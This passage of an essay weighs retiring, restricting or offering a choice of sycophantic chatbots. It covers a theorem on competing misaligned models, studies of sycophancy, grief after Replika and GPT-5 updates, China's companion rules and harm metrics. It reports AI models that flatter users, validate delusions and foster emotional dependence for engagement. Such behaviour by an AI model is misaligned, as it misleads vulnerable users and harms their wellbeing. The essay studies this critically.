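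People also disagree about which values are good. A restrained model has to decide when agreement is warranted, and reasonable people would decide differently. Suppose a woman wants to forgive her unfaithful husband. One adviser might support her, while another might ask whether she is afraid to be alone. If a service has only one model, everyone who asks gets the company's answer. A choice of models at least lets people leave one that keeps misjudging them.

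Providers may not know whom to protect, either. In the earlier example, only 19% of the people a detector flagged had the condition. Dependence is also hard to define. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies on bonds with robots and chatbots, which found that people's involvement varied widely and that the evidence did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A company that blocked "dependent" users would therefore be using a category that psychologists haven't agreed on.

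These arguments are strongest against retiring models and weakest against setting a minimum standard for all of them. A person can want a warm chatbot without wanting one that would help plan a suicide. A warning respects people's authority over their own tools because they can ignore it. A setting that let users lock in their own choice would also respect that authority. Someone with bipolar disorder could pick the restrained model while well and make that choice hard to change during a manic episode.

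### Can users do well by choosing among flawed models?

There is also a theoretical argument for choice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a user who can choose among several badly aligned models does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one.

Their user, Alice, has to pick an action but lacks information that the models have. Each company commits to a way for its model to talk, designed to serve the company's own aims. Alice works out how well she would do on average with each model and then uses only the best one. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to Alice's own interests:

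$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$

Here $u_A$ is how well things turn out for Alice, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she takes action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i$ is how well things turn out for company $i$. The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The term $c$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all actions and states.

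Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses medical models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model is biased towards its sponsor's drugs but otherwise optimises for patients' health. Averaged across the models, these biases cancel out and only the patients' interests remain.

Alice then does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided that the companies are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain by changing its model alone. If she did worse than that, any company could win her over by offering the perfectly aligned model, and she would gain more than $2\varepsilon$. The weighted average of the companies' gains from doing this is almost the same as Alice's gain, so it would be positive too. At least one company would therefore gain by changing its model, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

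Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of models can match a person's values when no single model does. They wrote 100 variations of an instruction to judge moral situations as an ordinary person would, and had a language model score 1,000 situations under each variation. The best weighted mix came substantially closer to the target scores than any single variation did. They found similar results for film ratings and opinion polls.

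This result supports offering a varied set of models, because its assumption is easier to meet when the models' aims differ more. But it applies poorly to a person in distress.

The models' biases may not cancel out, because sycophancy pushes most models the same way, whereas rewording an instruction produces errors in many directions. Ibrahim and colleagues had to strip validating language even from a chatbot that had no instruction to agree. Suppose that one company gives equal weight to the user's interests and to keeping her engaged, while another puts 70% of the weight on her interests and 30% on engagement. Every average of the two then puts at least 30% on engagement. If some outcomes are excellent for engagement and terrible for the user, and others are the reverse, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The theorem then guarantees only that she does no more than 0.6 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1.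 A company that charges a flat fee might lose money on long conversations, in which case it could help to balance the average.

Alice also has to know which model is best for her. Collina and colleagues allow for some mistakes in another version of the theorem, in which she talks to all the models and is more likely to take an action the better it looks to her, but doesn't always take the best one. Her average loss from these mistakes is at most $\ln(m)/\lambda$, where $m$ is the number of possible actions and $\lambda$ measures how sharply she distinguishes between them. With ten actions and a $\lambda$ of 10, that is 0.23. But these are random mistakes by someone whose beliefs follow the evidence. A man who is convinced that his family is poisoning him makes the same mistake every time, and he will judge a model that agrees with him to be the most accurate.

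The theorem also assumes that companies care about what Alice does, whether or not she picks their model, while real companies earn money when people pick theirs. This incentive would help users who could tell which model was best for them, because companies would compete to offer it. But if users choose by how understood they feel, companies will compete to make them feel understood instead.

The theorem is a stronger argument for giving a choice to people who are well, who can compare models over time and notice bad advice, than to people in a crisis.

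### The case for limits

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of personalities or styles is unlikely to be enough to curb sycophancy. Most participants in their experiment picked the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives, and research on real conversations shows that users can push a chatbot towards validating them. The researchers therefore think prevention will depend mainly on changing the models.

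People's preference for the sycophantic chatbot shows that offering a choice of models wouldn't stop them from using it, but it doesn't show that using it would hurt them. The team's evidence of harm is its three-week trial, in which people who used the sycophantic chatbot had slightly lower social satisfaction. About 41% of that effect came from a smaller gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and how understood they felt by other people. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was also more self-focused, and people intended more strongly to follow it.

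These harms are modest and were no larger among people with weaker social ties. If this holds for vulnerable people generally, it is a stronger reason to make every model less sycophantic than to keep vulnerable people away from a particular model.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of Replika users that covered two years and combined Reddit posts with interviews. Users found support in the app, but their posts showed more signs of distress over time. Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer at the university, said the constant support makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that people eventually "stop reaching out". The app may have caused the increase in distress, or people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it.

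*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that stopping can help. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

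This counts against the idea that taking a chatbot away mostly hurts people. But 84% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, and they had agreed to a break they knew was temporary. They also gave up every AI assistant, whereas someone who loses a model they love can open another chatbot the same evening. Retiring a model may therefore cause grief without leading people to spend more time with friends.

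### What removal costs

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two updates that many users experienced as a loss: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and ChatGPT's change to GPT-5 in August 2025 (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard Gazette). They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update. They classified each post by whether it was positive or negative, its main emotion, and whether it mentioned loss or mental health.

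| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Sadness and anger about loss also increased on both forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Mentions of mental health included words such as "depressed" and "suicide", which are not diagnoses.

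The jump right after each update makes it likely that the updates caused the distress people expressed. But the percentages describe posts, not users. If 100 ordinary posts included 20 negative ones, another 19 from people who came to complain would raise the share to about 33%, even if nobody else's mood had changed. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. He also suspects that the design of the apps and personal differences, such as having fewer offline friends, both contribute to the effect.

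The study ended after 30 days, so it can't show whether people recovered or were eventually better off. De Freitas says attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he worries that it leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

How a company retires a model may affect how much the loss harms users. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, found that users report grief comparable to losing a person and get no closure. They also found that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. The researchers expect more such losses as laws require companies to protect vulnerable users. Longer notice, a copy of old conversations and a chance to say goodbye would cost a company little, though nobody has shown how much they would help.

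### Where people go when an option closes

Paying users change services easily. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) analysed card payments by 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Depending on the company, only 20 to 45% of customers were still paying after a year. Switching increased around major model releases, and people's preferences for particular companies were much weaker than their preference for AI in general.

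A company that withdraws a popular model should therefore expect some subscribers to leave. These figures don't show how many would leave in search of validation. Many people subscribe for coding or office work, and someone who stops paying may return to a free plan, but Egan and colleagues excluded free users. People attached to one model may also behave differently from the average subscriber. They have little reason to switch while the model is available, but may look hard for something similar once it is gone.

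The size of the largest providers matters too. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June and found that the market was concentrated. If the few largest companies adopted the same minimum standard, a user who left one of them would probably face the same standard at their next provider.

Some users stay after a model is changed or retired and try to recreate the behaviour they lost. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on interviews, a survey and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that users wrote instructions to preserve a companion's behaviour when an update might change it. Retiring a model may therefore not eliminate its harmful behaviour unless the replacement refuses to adopt it.

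The largest recent example of users losing an option is in China. Its internet regulator and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover systems that imitate human personality in continuing emotional interactions with users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports that these services may not produce content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional reactions.

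The rules also forbid services from pandering to users excessively or inducing emotional dependence, and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives (姜, 2026, *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*). On the day they took effect, at least two major Chinese platforms removed the human-like companions that users had created. The ban on virtual partners applies to minors, but adults lost their companions too. Similarly, after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors in 2023, the company behind Replika removed a feature from adults far beyond Italy. A company that can't reliably tell who is a child, or what counts as inducing dependence, may find it safest to remove the option for everyone.

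Jiang interviewed more than ten people about what they did next. A restaurant owner in Shandong gave up and read her old conversations at night. A graduate student who had talked to the same character for 673 days tried to recreate it in another app but got poor results. Another woman paid to export 35,000 messages and moved her companion to a role-playing app within days. The new version had no sense of time, so it no longer reminded her to go to bed. A student at Peking University published a free tool for exporting conversations, and dozens of people wrote that they had used it to revive their companions. Some users loaded their exported messages into programs on their own machines.

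These stories can't show how common each response was, but they show that a determined user can keep a companion after a platform deletes it. When the companion runs on the user's own computer, no company refers the user to a crisis line or notices when a conversation turns dangerous. The rules may also make dependence harder to study. Many protesters insisted they weren't emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital property, although some described deep attachment in interviews.

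### Figures that improve when people leave

When users leave, the provider's figures no longer include any harm they suffer. Suppose the invented company retires its validating model. Some of the model's 4,000 vulnerable users leave for another company's equally validating chatbot, while all 9,800 of its other users move to the restrained model.

| What the 4,000 vulnerable users do | Weekly harms on the service | Weekly harms among those who left | Total |
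|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retirement | 517 | 0 | 517 |
| All move to the restrained model | 396 | 0 | 396 |
| Half move and half leave | 376 | 80 | 456 |
| All leave | 356 | 160 | 516 |

The company's own count is lowest in the last row, where retirement has prevented only one harm. In the second row, all users stay and 121 fewer people are harmed each week, but the company's figures look worse than if every user had left. Judging a retirement by the drop in harms on the service would therefore be a mistake, as would comparing two companies this way if one has driven its vulnerable users to the other.

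Retiring a model could even increase total harm. If half of its vulnerable users leave for another chatbot, total harm rises once their weekly risk there exceeds about 7%, compared with 4% on the retired model. Grief over losing the model would lower that threshold.

The same problem affects routing, age limits and a shared minimum if people notice them and leave, because the company can no longer see what happens to those people. To find out whether a restriction has made anyone safer, the company would have to recruit volunteers before announcing it and contact them again months later, including those who had left.
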